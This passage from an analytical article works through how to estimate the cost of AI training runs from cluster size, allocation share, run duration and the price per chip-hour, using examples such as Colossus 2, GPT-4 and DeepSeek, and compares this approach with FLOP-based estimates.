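which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together that is about fourfold, so *g* is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4 a year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI's 90% range for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its central estimate is that frontier runs will reach the limit in May 2027. If run length grows 1.4 times a year until then, a frontier model finished at the end of 2026 would have trained for about seven and a half months. An estimator could start from that figure when nothing else is known, but only with a wide range around it. Epoch AI also points out that developers can add newly bought chips during a run, so the limit isn't strict.

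The data are also limited, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* had estimates of both duration and compute for only 19 of 42 frontier models. That analysis assumed a limit of one year instead of nine months and projected that runs would reach it around 2029. The uncertainty about an individual model's training duration can be nearly as large as for Grok 3. For example, Epoch AI estimates 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5.

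Whatever the source, the length to use is calendar time, including interruptions such as the ones Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1.

### Runs without a clear end

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to say when a run stopped, because a developer can keep training as long as the model keeps improving. The release date may then depend more on competitors than on the training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI could have scaled up GPT-5's post-training further, but that this would have taken more time and OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure.

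Delays can make a training run look longer than it was. xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 but still hadn't by early December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article. In April, Musk said that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but didn't say which would become Grok 5. In November, he thought Grok 5 might need another two or three months. Meanwhile, engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the training software from scratch. If Grok 5 comes out in January 2027, counting from April would give a nine-month run, but there is no evidence that any single model trained for that whole time.

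Many releases are also updates of an earlier model and share its pretraining. Cottier and colleagues left out fine-tuned versions of models already on their list to avoid counting the same costs twice. Suppose a base model costs $100 million to train and each of three updates costs $5 million. The four models cost $115 million in total, but counting the base model's cost in each would give $415 million.

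If a developer keeps updating a model, the estimator has to choose a cutoff and state it. For example, an estimate could cover the cost of Grok 3 as released on February 17, 2025, and count later training toward later versions.

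## How much of the cluster the run used

Multiplying the number of chips in a cluster by the length of a run gives the most chip-hours the run could have used, provided it was confined to that cluster. The true figure is usually lower because some chips sit idle or broken, and the owner may also be training other models, testing ideas, answering users' queries (inference) or renting chips to outside customers.

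The allocation share turns the limit into an estimate:

**allocation share = chip-hours reserved for the run ÷ (chips in the cluster × hours in the period)**

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips over a period of 120 days, or 288 million chip-hours. One run has 40% of the chips for 90 of those days and none for the other 30. It uses 40,000 × 90 × 24, or 86.4 million chip-hours, so its allocation share is 0.3. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $173 million, while charging it for the whole cluster would give $576 million. Applying the 40% to all 120 days would give $230 million, which is a third too high.

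A share has to be stated with the period it covers. Over the 90 days alone, the same run has a share of 0.4 and costs the same $173 million. Taking the share from one source and the dates from another can introduce errors. If the share changes partway, the estimator has to split the run into periods, as with a growing cluster. If the run had used the whole cluster for the last 30 days, it would have used 158 million chip-hours, a share of 0.55.

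Idle chips count towards a run if engineers are holding them ready as spares for it or if they are waiting for the job to restart. Chips that nobody reserved don't count, although the owner still pays for them. Spreading that expense over all the jobs on a cluster with 85% of its chips in use adds about 18% to the cost of each job.

### Seven models at Colossus 2

The seven models that Musk listed at Colossus 2 on April 8, 2026, varied widely in size. alby13's *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (2026), a blog post written partly with AI, lists two with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion, one with 10 trillion and a new version of the image and video generator Grok Imagine. The post is a weak source, but 凤凰网 also reports seven models and gives the same sizes for the two largest.

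The list doesn't include how many chips each model had, so an outsider has to guess. An equal split would give each model 14%, which is presumably too little for the largest. Leaving out Grok Imagine and dividing the chips in proportion to parameter count would give the 10-trillion model 10/21 of them, or 48%. But developers often train larger models on more data, which makes training compute grow roughly with the square of the parameter count. Dividing the chips in proportion to compute would then raise the model's share to 70%.

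Musk also said that pretraining the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about two months, according to alby13. Colossus 2 had about 220,000 chips from April 6, by Epoch AI's dates, which amounts to 317 million chip-hours over 60 days. The model's share would be 45 million, 151 million or 222 million chip-hours under the three splits, so the cost is uncertain by a factor of five even with the chip count and duration fixed. Parameter counts may also be a poor guide to the split, since some models, such as DeepSeek-V4, use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

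### The tenants

SpaceX said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on May 20, that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting out capacity across both Colossus sites to Anthropic, a competitor. Willison (2026) quotes the passage.

An amended version of the filing gives the number of chips as "approximately 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs", as quoted by the investment newsletter robonomics in *SpaceX*. The final prospectus of June 12 has the same figure, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Most of these chips were at the older site, Colossus 1. Epoch AI records that Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would use all of Colossus 1, which it described as over 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX then moved its training to Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. An estimate for a Grok model trained after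 that handover should therefore exclude Colossus 1.

Subtracting Colossus 1's 220,000 to 230,000 chips from 325,000 leaves 95,000 to 105,000 for Anthropic at Colossus 2. The expansion added Colossus 2's GB200s, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. If all of Anthropic's chips there were GB200s, Anthropic took nearly all of the first batch of 110,000 and left the newer GB300s for Grok.

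Two more customers signed up in June. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs, all due by October. Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). The table compares these commitments with the 440,000 chips that Epoch AI's June estimate implies for Colossus 2. It assumes that Google's and Reflection's chips are all at Colossus 2, which is likely because Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1.

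| Claim on Colossus 2 | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 95,000–105,000 | 325,000 minus the chips at Colossus 1 |
| Google | 110,000 | SpaceX's filing |
| Reflection AI | 18,000–39,000 | its payments, at Google's or Anthropic's price per chip |
| Left for SpaceX | 186,000–217,000 | 440,000 minus the rows above |

SpaceX would keep 42–49% of the site for all its own work. robonomics estimated a larger share, with about 40% of the site leased out, because it left out Reflection and used the unconfirmed total of 550,000 chips.

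If the seven models were still sharing SpaceX's remaining chips, and the largest model had between 14% and 70% of them, it would be using 6–35% of Colossus 2. The top of that range assumes that SpaceX used none of those chips to serve Grok's users. The largest model also may not be Grok 5.

A rental bill is weak evidence of a chip count unless the price per chip is known. By autumn, Anthropic had enlarged its agreements and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity in December, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's filing. That is 2.5 times the June rate of $1.25 billion. If the number of chips had grown in proportion, Anthropic would have about 806,000, almost as many as Epoch AI's combined estimate for both sites in late November, leaving almost none for Google or Grok. More likely,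 Anthropic is paying more per chip for at least part of the new capacity, or some of that capacity is in buildings that were not yet running.

The contract dates are more useful. According to Cape Fear Advisors, neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, and the notice period is 90 days. Unless the companies renegotiate, SpaceX can't reclaim any of Anthropic's chips before about April 2027. If Grok 5 comes out before then, an estimator can exclude those chips from the pool from the day they changed hands.

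Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported in late November that Musk had sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine, which was on the April list, and had told engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence. Rent from Anthropic and Google now makes up more than half of SpaceX's revenue, so idle chips mean lost income. A share of the cluster calculated from the April list wouldn't hold throughout a run that lasted into the winter.

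### What job records show

Companies rarely publish how they divide a cluster, but a few research groups have released records from the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs. These records show how much chip time large jobs take when many users share a cluster.

The largest set of records comes from Meta. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months on two clusters, with 4 million jobs and over 150 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. RSC-1 has 16,000 chips and trained some of Meta's language models, while RSC-2 has 8,000 and mostly serves computer vision research. Over 90% of the jobs used less than one eight-chip server, but together they took under 10% of the chip time. Jobs with 256 or more chips took 66% of the time on RSC-1 and 52% on RSC-2. The largest jobs, with around 4,000 chips, took only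 12%.

Chip time is split more unevenly among jobs on clusters dedicated to developing language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Kalos and Seren, each with a little over 2,000 A100s, from March to August 2023. On Kalos, 92.9% of the jobs were evaluations, which test a model's abilities, but they used 0.8% of the chip time. *SAKURAONE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a cluster whose single tenant was developing a language model.

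| Cluster | Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Seren | pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| SAKURAONE | 17 or more servers | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Meta RSC-1 | 256 or more chips | under 10% | 66% |
| Meta RSC-2 | 256 or more chips | under 10% | 52% |

The 94% figure is too high to use as the allocation share for a cluster devoted to language models, because it covers pretraining for the laboratory's whole family of models, from 7 billion to over 123 billion parameters. The laboratory also served its models to users from a separate cluster, so inference did not compete with training for chips. A company that trains and serves models on the same chips would have a lower figure.

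These percentages also have a different denominator from the allocation share, since they are shares of the time that jobs occupied, whereas the allocation share is a fraction of the cluster's total capacity. On average, 83% of the capacity of Meta's RSC-1 was in use, so its jobs of 256 or more chips took about 55% of total capacity. At Shanghai, around 30% of the chips were idle. If no job had reserved those chips, and the two clusters there were equally idle, pretraining's 94% share of Kalos's occupied time would be 66% of its capacity.

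A single training run can also span many jobs. Meta's scheduler stops any job after seven days, so a pretraining run that lasts for weeks is recorded as several jobs, and hardware failures split it further. On Meta's clusters, jobs with 1,024 chips ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, and Kokolis and colleagues projected 1.8 hours for jobs with 16,384 chips. An analyst who counted only the jobs marked "completed" would miss most of the work, since completed jobs used 20–30% of the chip time in the Shanghai records.

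The best evidence for a single run is the size of the biggest jobs. The Shanghai team profiled the training of a model with 123 billion parameters on 2,048 chips, which is 85% of Kalos or 90% of Seren. Kokolis and colleagues put the largest feasible run on RSC-1 at about two-thirds of the cluster, or roughly 12,000 chips, though 12,000 is three-quarters of the cluster's 16,000. The largest jobs that xAI reported at Colossus 1 also took about three-quarters of the chips. A run at full size can therefore take most of a cluster, but these figures don't show how long it stayed at that size. The clusters with full records are also tiny compared with Colossus 2.

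### Final runs and company-wide spending

Another approach is to estimate the fraction of a company's research computing that goes to final runs. For each of the three companies mentioned earlier, Denain and Wu divided the estimated cost of final runs by total spending on research and development compute.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
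| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents the two Chinese companies published when they sold shares in Hong Kong, while OpenAI's is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by applying the FLOP-based method to the models in Epoch AI's database, assuming that chips ran at 15–35% of their peak in pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. They drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs to get a range. They also assumed a one-quarter lag between spending and release, so they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025.

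MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on its Hailuo video models. The estimated cost of training one of them, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million because MiniMax didn't publish enough to pin down the compute. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, although 12.2% is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo. Z.ai's share is overstated because its total covers fees to outside computing providers but not the cost of the company's own hardware. For reinforcement learning, the article's main text assumes that chips ran at 5–20% of their peak, but its appendix gives 1–10%, and halving the rate doubles the estimated cost of that phase.

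These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Three companies are also a small sample, as Denain and Wu acknowledge. They looked for signs that companies behind the frontier spend less on exploration because they can copy what works. MiniMax's spending fitted that idea, but Z.ai's didn't.

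Even a precise company-wide share would be the wrong number to use in the formula for one cluster. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips for research, with 30,000 in its main cluster and the rest in smaller ones. Its only final run of the year uses 24,000 chips in the main cluster for five months. The run therefore uses 120,000 of the company's 1.2 million chip-months that year, or 10%, but it uses 80% of the main cluster during those five months. An estimator who applied 10% to the main cluster would get an answer eight times too low.

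The company-wide share applies only to the company-wide total, and the result covers all the models released in the period. OpenAI's $480 million paid for several final runs, so if the estimate is right, no single run cost more than that.

### Why a company's total chip count misleads

The same problem arises when people start from all the chips a company owns or rents. Most of those chips are serving users or running smaller experiments. They are often in clusters with no fast connection to each other, so the size of the largest run depends on the size of the largest cluster.

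Some estimates in 2024 put training spending at around $3 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 1.5 billion chip-hours, enough to keep more than 300,000 H100s busy for six months. No publicly known training cluster was close to that size, and the first with 100,000 H100s appeared only in the second half of the year. Most of the $3 billion must therefore have gone to something other than a single run.

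A better starting point is the size of the leading clusters when developers were training the models of that generation. From mid-2023 to early 2024 that was typically about 20,000 H100s, and a typical run lasted about four months:

20,000 chips × 2,920 hours × $2 ≈ $117 million

A rough estimate of the run's cost is $120 million, or 4% of $3 billion. At 40% utilization, the chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. That seems reasonable, because the Meta model was about as capable as its competitors and Meta had trained it by fairly conservative methods. Rivals with better methods would have needed less compute for the same result. Amodei said in June 2024 that the models then in use cost about $100 million to train, which also supports the estimate.

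The $120 million estimate may be wrong for a particular model, because 20,000 chips and four months are typical values and a company could have had a bigger cluster that nobody outside knew about. It also assumes the run used the whole cluster, an allocation share of 1. But it gets the order of magnitude right, while an estimate based on the total chip count is off by a factor of 25. Company-wide bills are still a useful check, because a final run can't cost more than the company spent.

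### Runs spread over several sites

So far the error has been to charge a run for too much of a cluster. The opposite happens when part of the training took place somewhere else. Chips × days at one site is then no longer an upper limit, and the estimator has to add up the sites:

**chip-hours = (chips × share × hours at site 1) + (chips × share × hours at site 2) + …**

If a run reserves 50,000 chips at one site for 90 days and 30,000 at another for 40 days, it uses 137 million chip-hours. Counting only the first site gives 108 million, which is 21% too low.

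A single training job is hard to run across distant sites. The chips repeatedly combine their results before moving to the next step, so one slow chip or connection can delay all the others. SpaceX had both problems when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Tom's Hardware also said that the site's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok. This can only apply to the later, mixed cluster, since the original 100,000 chips were all H100s. For a Grok run in 2026, it would probably be wrong to count the two sites as one cluster.

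Training a model at two sites one after the other is much easier. A developer can pretrain it at one, copy the parameters and continue at the other. In a post on May 18, 2026, reproduced in Basenor's *Grok Gets Major Upgrades* (2026), Musk described a new Grok release as "Partially trained on Colossus 2". He didn't say where the rest of the training took place or how large a part it was. An estimate based on Colossus 2 alone would be too low if it correctly counted the training done there, because it would omit the rest. It could be too high if it assumed the run used the whole site. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the two errors cancel.

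### Clues that narrow the share

The best evidence is a developer's own statement of how many chips a run used. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for V3, so an estimate for that run doesn't depend on how many other chips DeepSeek had. A general statement about job size is weaker evidence. xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips, which shows what Colossus 1 could do in February 2025, but it didn't say whether those jobs included Grok 3, whose pretraining had ended in early January.

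Leases are the next most reliable evidence, because a company that sells shares has to describe its important contracts carefully. Once a lease starts, the owner can no longer use the leased chips for its own runs, as at Colossus 1 from May 2026. Estimators should check whether the lease had reached full capacity at the time of the run, since Anthropic's was still growing in June and Google's had until the end of September to reach it.

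A company's other models also help in estimating a run's share of the cluster. If the company released three large models within a few months and had only one large cluster, none of them can have had all of it throughout. However, a count of releases misses models that were trained but never released, which may include some of the seven on Musk's April list. The network also limits the share. If a site has 200,000 chips but the fast network connects only 100,000 of them, a tightly synchronised job can't use much more than half.

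Without evidence of what share of the cluster a run used, a single default would give false precision. For a cluster built for one flagship model, the job records and xAI's statement make 50–90% a plausible range during the main phase of pretraining. For a site like Colossus 2, with several large models and outside tenants, 6–35% is easier to defend. The top of that second range is nearly six times the bottom, a larger uncertainty than the one about how long Grok 3 trained.

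## What an hour of chip time costs

The last factor in the formula is the price of a chip-hour. "Cost per chip" can mean the rent for an hour, the value an owner's chip loses in that hour plus the electricity, or the full price of buying the chip, which isn't an hourly price.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, using 21.6 million chip-hours. The chips are new and cost $40,000 each, including servers and networking. The market rent is $2 per chip-hour.

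| Figure | Question it answers | Cost of the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | What would it cost to hire the chips for this run? | $43 million |
| Amortized cost plus energy | How much hardware value and electricity did the run use up? | $34 million |
| Acquisition | How much did the cluster cost to buy? | $400 million |

Cottier and colleagues recommend amortized cost for studying the long-run economics of training and running models, and acquisition cost for judging how much capital a newcomer would need and put at risk.

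### Buying the cluster

A chip is useless for training without a server around it and a network connecting it to the others. When Cottier and colleagues know only the price of a single GPU, they scale it up:

**acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23**

The factor of 1.64 covers the rest of the server, including memory, ordinary processors, the links between chips and the manufacturer's markup. It comes from comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip servers with the price of eight separate chips, which gave factors of 1.54 to 1.69 for three older generations. The factor of 1.23 covers the network between servers, assuming it makes up 19% of the cluster's cost.

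Together the two factors double the price, raising the cost of DeepSeek-V3's cluster from $61 million for the bare chips to about $124 million. That may be a little high, because one cost breakdown of an H100 server implies a factor nearer 1.4 than 1.64. If a source gives the price of a whole server, only the 1.23 factor applies.

Google's TPUs are harder to price because Google had rented them out but never sold them when the paper appeared. The paper makes a low estimate from manufacturing costs and a high one from GPUs of similar performance. For the TPU v4, these are about $2,200 and $12,100, and the paper uses a middle value of about $5,200. It puts the uncertainty in its acquisition costs at a factor of two for GPU clusters and about four or five for TPUs.

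The paper's figures exclude the data center building, its staff and maintenance, interest on any loan for the hardware, and the cost of acquiring training data. Other sources include different costs. For example, Epoch AI's $12.9 billion figure for Colossus 1 includes buildings.

A cluster's estimated cost can depend heavily on what the estimate includes. An early draft of SpaceX's IPO filing put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, and Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* concluded that SpaceX would recover its spending with less than a month of rent from Anthropic. For 430 megawatts, that comes to $1.2 billion, or about $5,300 for each of the 220,000 chips. Nvidia's newest chips cost many times that, so the figure almost certainly excluded them. Epoch AI estimates that the same two clusters cost $18.6 billion.

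### Hardware and electricity used up

Cottier and colleagues get their 28% annual loss of value from the rate at which GPUs had been improving in performance per dollar, 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. A chip's value when training begins is:

**start value = acquisition cost ÷ e^(0.322 × years since the chip became available)**

The 0.322 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. For GPUs, the clock starts 90 days after the chip goes on sale, to allow for delivery. The run then uses up part of the remaining value:

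**amortized cost ≈ start value × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322**

Dividing chip-hours by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives chip-years. The hypothetical run takes 2,466 chip-years. If each chip costs $40,000 and loses value at a rate of 0.322 a year, the run uses up $31.8 million of chip value, or $1.47 per chip-hour. If the chips had been available for a year before training began, each would be worth $29,000 at the start, and the run would use up $23 million.

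The second formula treats the loss as a straight line, although it is a curve. For the invented run, the exact calculation gives $30.6 million, 4% less than the formula does. Accepting this small error lets an estimator use only the total chip-hours, without knowing the number of chips and the length of the run separately.

Electricity is a separate term:

**energy cost = price per kWh × rated server power per chip × share of rated power drawn × building overhead × chip-hours**

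The paper assumes that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power on average and TPU servers 43%. Cooling and power losses multiply electricity use by 1.1 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a multiplier of 1.25, the invented run's electricity bill is $2.3 million. That brings the total to $34 million, and electricity is 7% of it. Across the models in the paper, electricity averaged 9% of the total cost and the chips themselves 44%.

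The depreciation rate affects the cost more than the electricity price does, and its 90% range is 0.10 to 0.18. Using the low end cut the paper's cost estimates by 15% on average, and using the high end raised them by 10%. With a faster rate, chips are worth less when training starts but lose a larger share of that value during the run, so the two effects partly cancel. New chips have lost no value before the run, so their cost is more sensitive to the rate. The hypothetical run would use up $23 million of hardware at the low rate and $41 million at the high rate.

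The formulas can be tried on GPT-4, using the leaked count of 25,000 A100s and a run of about 95 days. The A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020, and the paper's server factor for it is 1.66:

25,000 chips × $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $766 million

The paper's estimate of the hardware's purchase price is $800 million. A 95-day run ending in August 2022 would have started in May, about 1.75 years after the A100 became available. By then the hardware was worth $455 million. The run used up about 8.4% of that, or $38 million. Electricity brings the total to roughly the $40 million that the paper reports, which is a twentieth of the purchase price. Both figures are for a 2023 model and chips that are now two generations old, and a leading cluster now costs tens of billions of dollars.

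### Whether to charge the run for the whole purchase

Some analysts think $40 million badly understates the cost of making GPT-4, and would count the purchase price of the cluster instead. They point out that the lowest hourly rates require commitments of several years, far longer than any training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a three-year lease on the hypothetical cluster would cost $526 million, more than buying it. The $43 million rental figure applies only if the developer can use the chips for other work, or rent them to someone else, for the remaining 33 months.

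On this view, the cost of a model is the price of the hardware plus about a year of salaries, electricity and other running costs. By that measure, GPT-4 cost around half a billion dollars, while renting the chips for the final run at a long-term rate would have cost perhaps $60 million. Depreciation is also hard to estimate in such a fast-moving market. If a model fails because customers don't want to pay for AI, the chips that trained it will probably lose resale value too.

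Chips remain usable after a training run, so the run accounts for only part of their purchase price. Suppose a company buys 25,000 A100s for $375 million and keeps them for 18 months, spending six on experiments, three on the final run and nine on serving users. Developing the model took half of that time, so its share of the purchase price is $188 million, including $63 million for the final run. Charging every model the full price would count the same chips repeatedly, and three models trained in turn on a $400 million cluster would appear to cost a total of $1.2 billion.

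The reply is persuasive for the cost of a single run, and Colossus 1 is good evidence for it. Its oldest H100s had been running for about 20 months when SpaceX rented the whole site to Anthropic. But reuse is never perfect, so an owner's true cost is somewhat higher than the amortization formula gives, though far below the full purchase price. User demand takes time to fill thousands of chips after training stops, and engineers may have to repeat part of a run. A company that sells its chips may not be able to buy new ones in time for the next model. The purchase price is still the better figure for a government that wants to know who could afford to train such a model.

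### Renting

Calculating rental cost only requires multiplying chip-hours by the hourly price, since cloud prices already include energy and networking. The difficulty is choosing the right price. Cottier and colleagues estimate when the developer obtained the hardware, and match each model with its chip type and most likely cloud provider. They use the rate for a three-year commitment even when the developer probably committed for less, because they asked several providers for quotes and found that customers could often negotiate prices well below the public list.

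The paper's rental-based costs, which average about double its amortized ones, also reflect past prices, since the price data end in 2023. The paper treats them as overestimates because leading developers usually own their chips or have private deals. That is reasonable, but rent also has to cover the building, staff, interest and the hours when the chip sits idle. An owner pays for those too, and the amortized figure leaves them out.

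Rents in late 2026 are well above $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two H100 prices for the same week of October. The lower, $2.74, is an index of actual transactions at "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The higher is the median of 36 advertised rates. Prices for the newer B200 and B300 come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

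| Chip | Date in 2026 | Type of price | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | mid-October | transactions | $2.74 |
| H100 | October 12–18 | advertised | $3.53 |
| B200 | week to November 28 | implied | $9.52 |
| B300 | week to November 28 | implied | $10.85 |

Using the advertised H100 price instead of the transaction price would raise an estimate by 29%. The weekly price changes in that last headline are also large enough to matter, so an estimate should use a price from around the time of the run, or of the contract that supplied the chips, and state its date. Repricing DeepSeek-V3 at October's $2.74 would raise its estimated cost from $5.6 million to $7.6 million.

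These rents are hard to reconcile with the depreciation formula. The H100 came out in September 2022, so by October 2026 the formula values it at 29% of its original price. If it cost $40,000 to $60,000 installed, it should now be worth $12,000 to $18,000, and an hour of its time should cost the owner about 53 to 75 cents, including electricity. The market rent is four to five times that. At $2.74 an hour, a fully booked H100 brings in $24,000 a year, which is more than the formula says the chip is worth, so an owner would be unlikely to sell at the formula's price.

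Scarcity is the most likely explanation. The formula tracks how fast new chips improve, but a buyer who can't get new chips will pay well for old ones. The formula's amortized cost isn't necessarily too low, because if old chips are holding their value, they are worth more at the start of a run but may lose less during it. For a run on older chips in 2026, actual resale prices at the start and end of the run would be better evidence than the 0.14 rate.

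### The price in Anthropic's contract

Large developers negotiate their own terms, and the June terms of Anthropic's lease from SpaceX make it possible to calculate one such price. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly fee of $1.25 billion, according to The Deep Dive, and the chip count is the 325,000 or so in SpaceX's final prospectus. An average month has 730 hours:

$1.25 billion ÷ 325,000 chips ÷ 730 hours ≈ $5.27 per chip-hour

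The $5.27 an hour is the full rate, averaged over very different chips. Anthropic paid less in May and June, while SpaceX was still handing over the chips. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 H100s and H200s, which leaves roughly 125,000 GB200s across the two sites. If the older chips are worth October's $2.74 an hour, each GB200 must account for about $9.30. At the advertised $3.53 for the older chips, each GB200 comes to about $8. Both results are near November's market price for a B200, the GPU inside a GB200 module, so the contract looks roughly in line with the market. This comparison is rough because it applies autumn rents to a May contract and treats H200s as H100s. The $5.27 average would be a poor estimate of the hourly cost of a run on either type of chip alone, because it is nearly twice October's transaction price for an H100 and not much more than half of November's price for a B200.

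Google pays more per chip than Anthropic. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports a contract for roughly 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029, which works out to $11.46 per chip-hour. If all of them are recent chips, the fair comparison is with the $8 to $9.30 for Anthropic's GB200s, which reduces Google's premium from more than 100% to roughly 25–50%.

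The length of the commitment also affects the price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) based its total on three years of payments, but the June terms let either side give 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk called the deal a 180-day lease. Buyers usually pay extra for flexibility, so $5.27 is not a reliable three-year rate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on costlier short-term computing at $5.0 billion for one quarter.

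The same division doesn't work for the enlarged agreements of October, since Anthropic's filing gives no chip count.

SpaceX owns the chips it uses for its own training runs. At Epoch AI's figure of $81,000 per chip for Colossus 2, including the building, the amortization formula gives a hardware cost of about $3 an hour for a new chip, and electricity adds about 15 cents. But SpaceX can't sell the hours it uses for Grok, and it told regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity if the agreements ended. Measured by the rent it gives up, the same hour costs SpaceX $8 to $11.

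## How the method compares with estimates that start from FLOP

A price per chip-hour is no use without a number of chip-hours to multiply it by, and there are two ways to get that number. The cluster-and-duration method starts from the hardware:

**chip-hours = chips in the cluster × allocation share × hours**

The FLOP-based method starts from the arithmetic that the training required:

**chip-hours = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 3,600)**

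The part in brackets is the number of FLOP one chip performs in an hour. According to Nvidia, an H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. At 40% utilization, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a run that requires 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a million chip-hours.

Both methods finish by multiplying chip-hours by the same hourly price. If two estimators assume the same chip at $2 an hour but get different costs for a run, their chip-hour estimates must differ.

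### Counting the operations

For most language models, a short rule gives the training FLOP:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The forward pass produces a prediction. For each token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count again each time.

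Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few parts of the model. For these, Epoch AI counts only the active parameters, meaning the ones that work on a given token. For DeepSeek-V4, that means 49 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 33 times too high. The correct FLOP count would take roughly 5 to 9 million chip-hours on H100s at 30–50% utilization, or $11 million to $18 million at $2 an hour. This cost is only a rough estimate because DeepSeek may have used other chips or a faster number format, but it required no information about the cluster or the dates.

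The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a text with each other. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per training sequence of 8,192 tokens, while the rule gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶, about 8% less. The shortfall grows with sequence length.

### Which estimate needs the utilization guess

Epoch AI estimates training FLOP for a database, and it prefers counting operations to working from hardware when it has enough information. Converting chips and days to FLOP requires assuming a utilization, which may be wrong. A cost estimate needs that assumption only if it starts from FLOP rather than from chips and days, so Epoch AI's preference is not a reason to distrust the cluster-and-duration method for estimating cost.

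OpenAI trained iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on V100s, an older Nvidia chip. In a worked example, Epoch AI assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their peak and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. An estimator who wants the cost doesn't need that assumption and can price the 2,500 chip-days as 60,000 chip-hours. Someone who started from the FLOP figure and assumed 40% utilization would get 45,000 chip-hours, a quarter too few.

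Published estimates often mix the two methods. Cottier and colleagues derive some of their chip-hours from training FLOP and the speed the chips achieved, which lets them cover more models. A cost calculated as chip-hours times price may therefore depend on an earlier guess about utilization. Cottier and colleagues put the uncertainty in their chip-hours at a factor of three.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

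Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is still useful for comparing the methods because Meta published the inputs for both.

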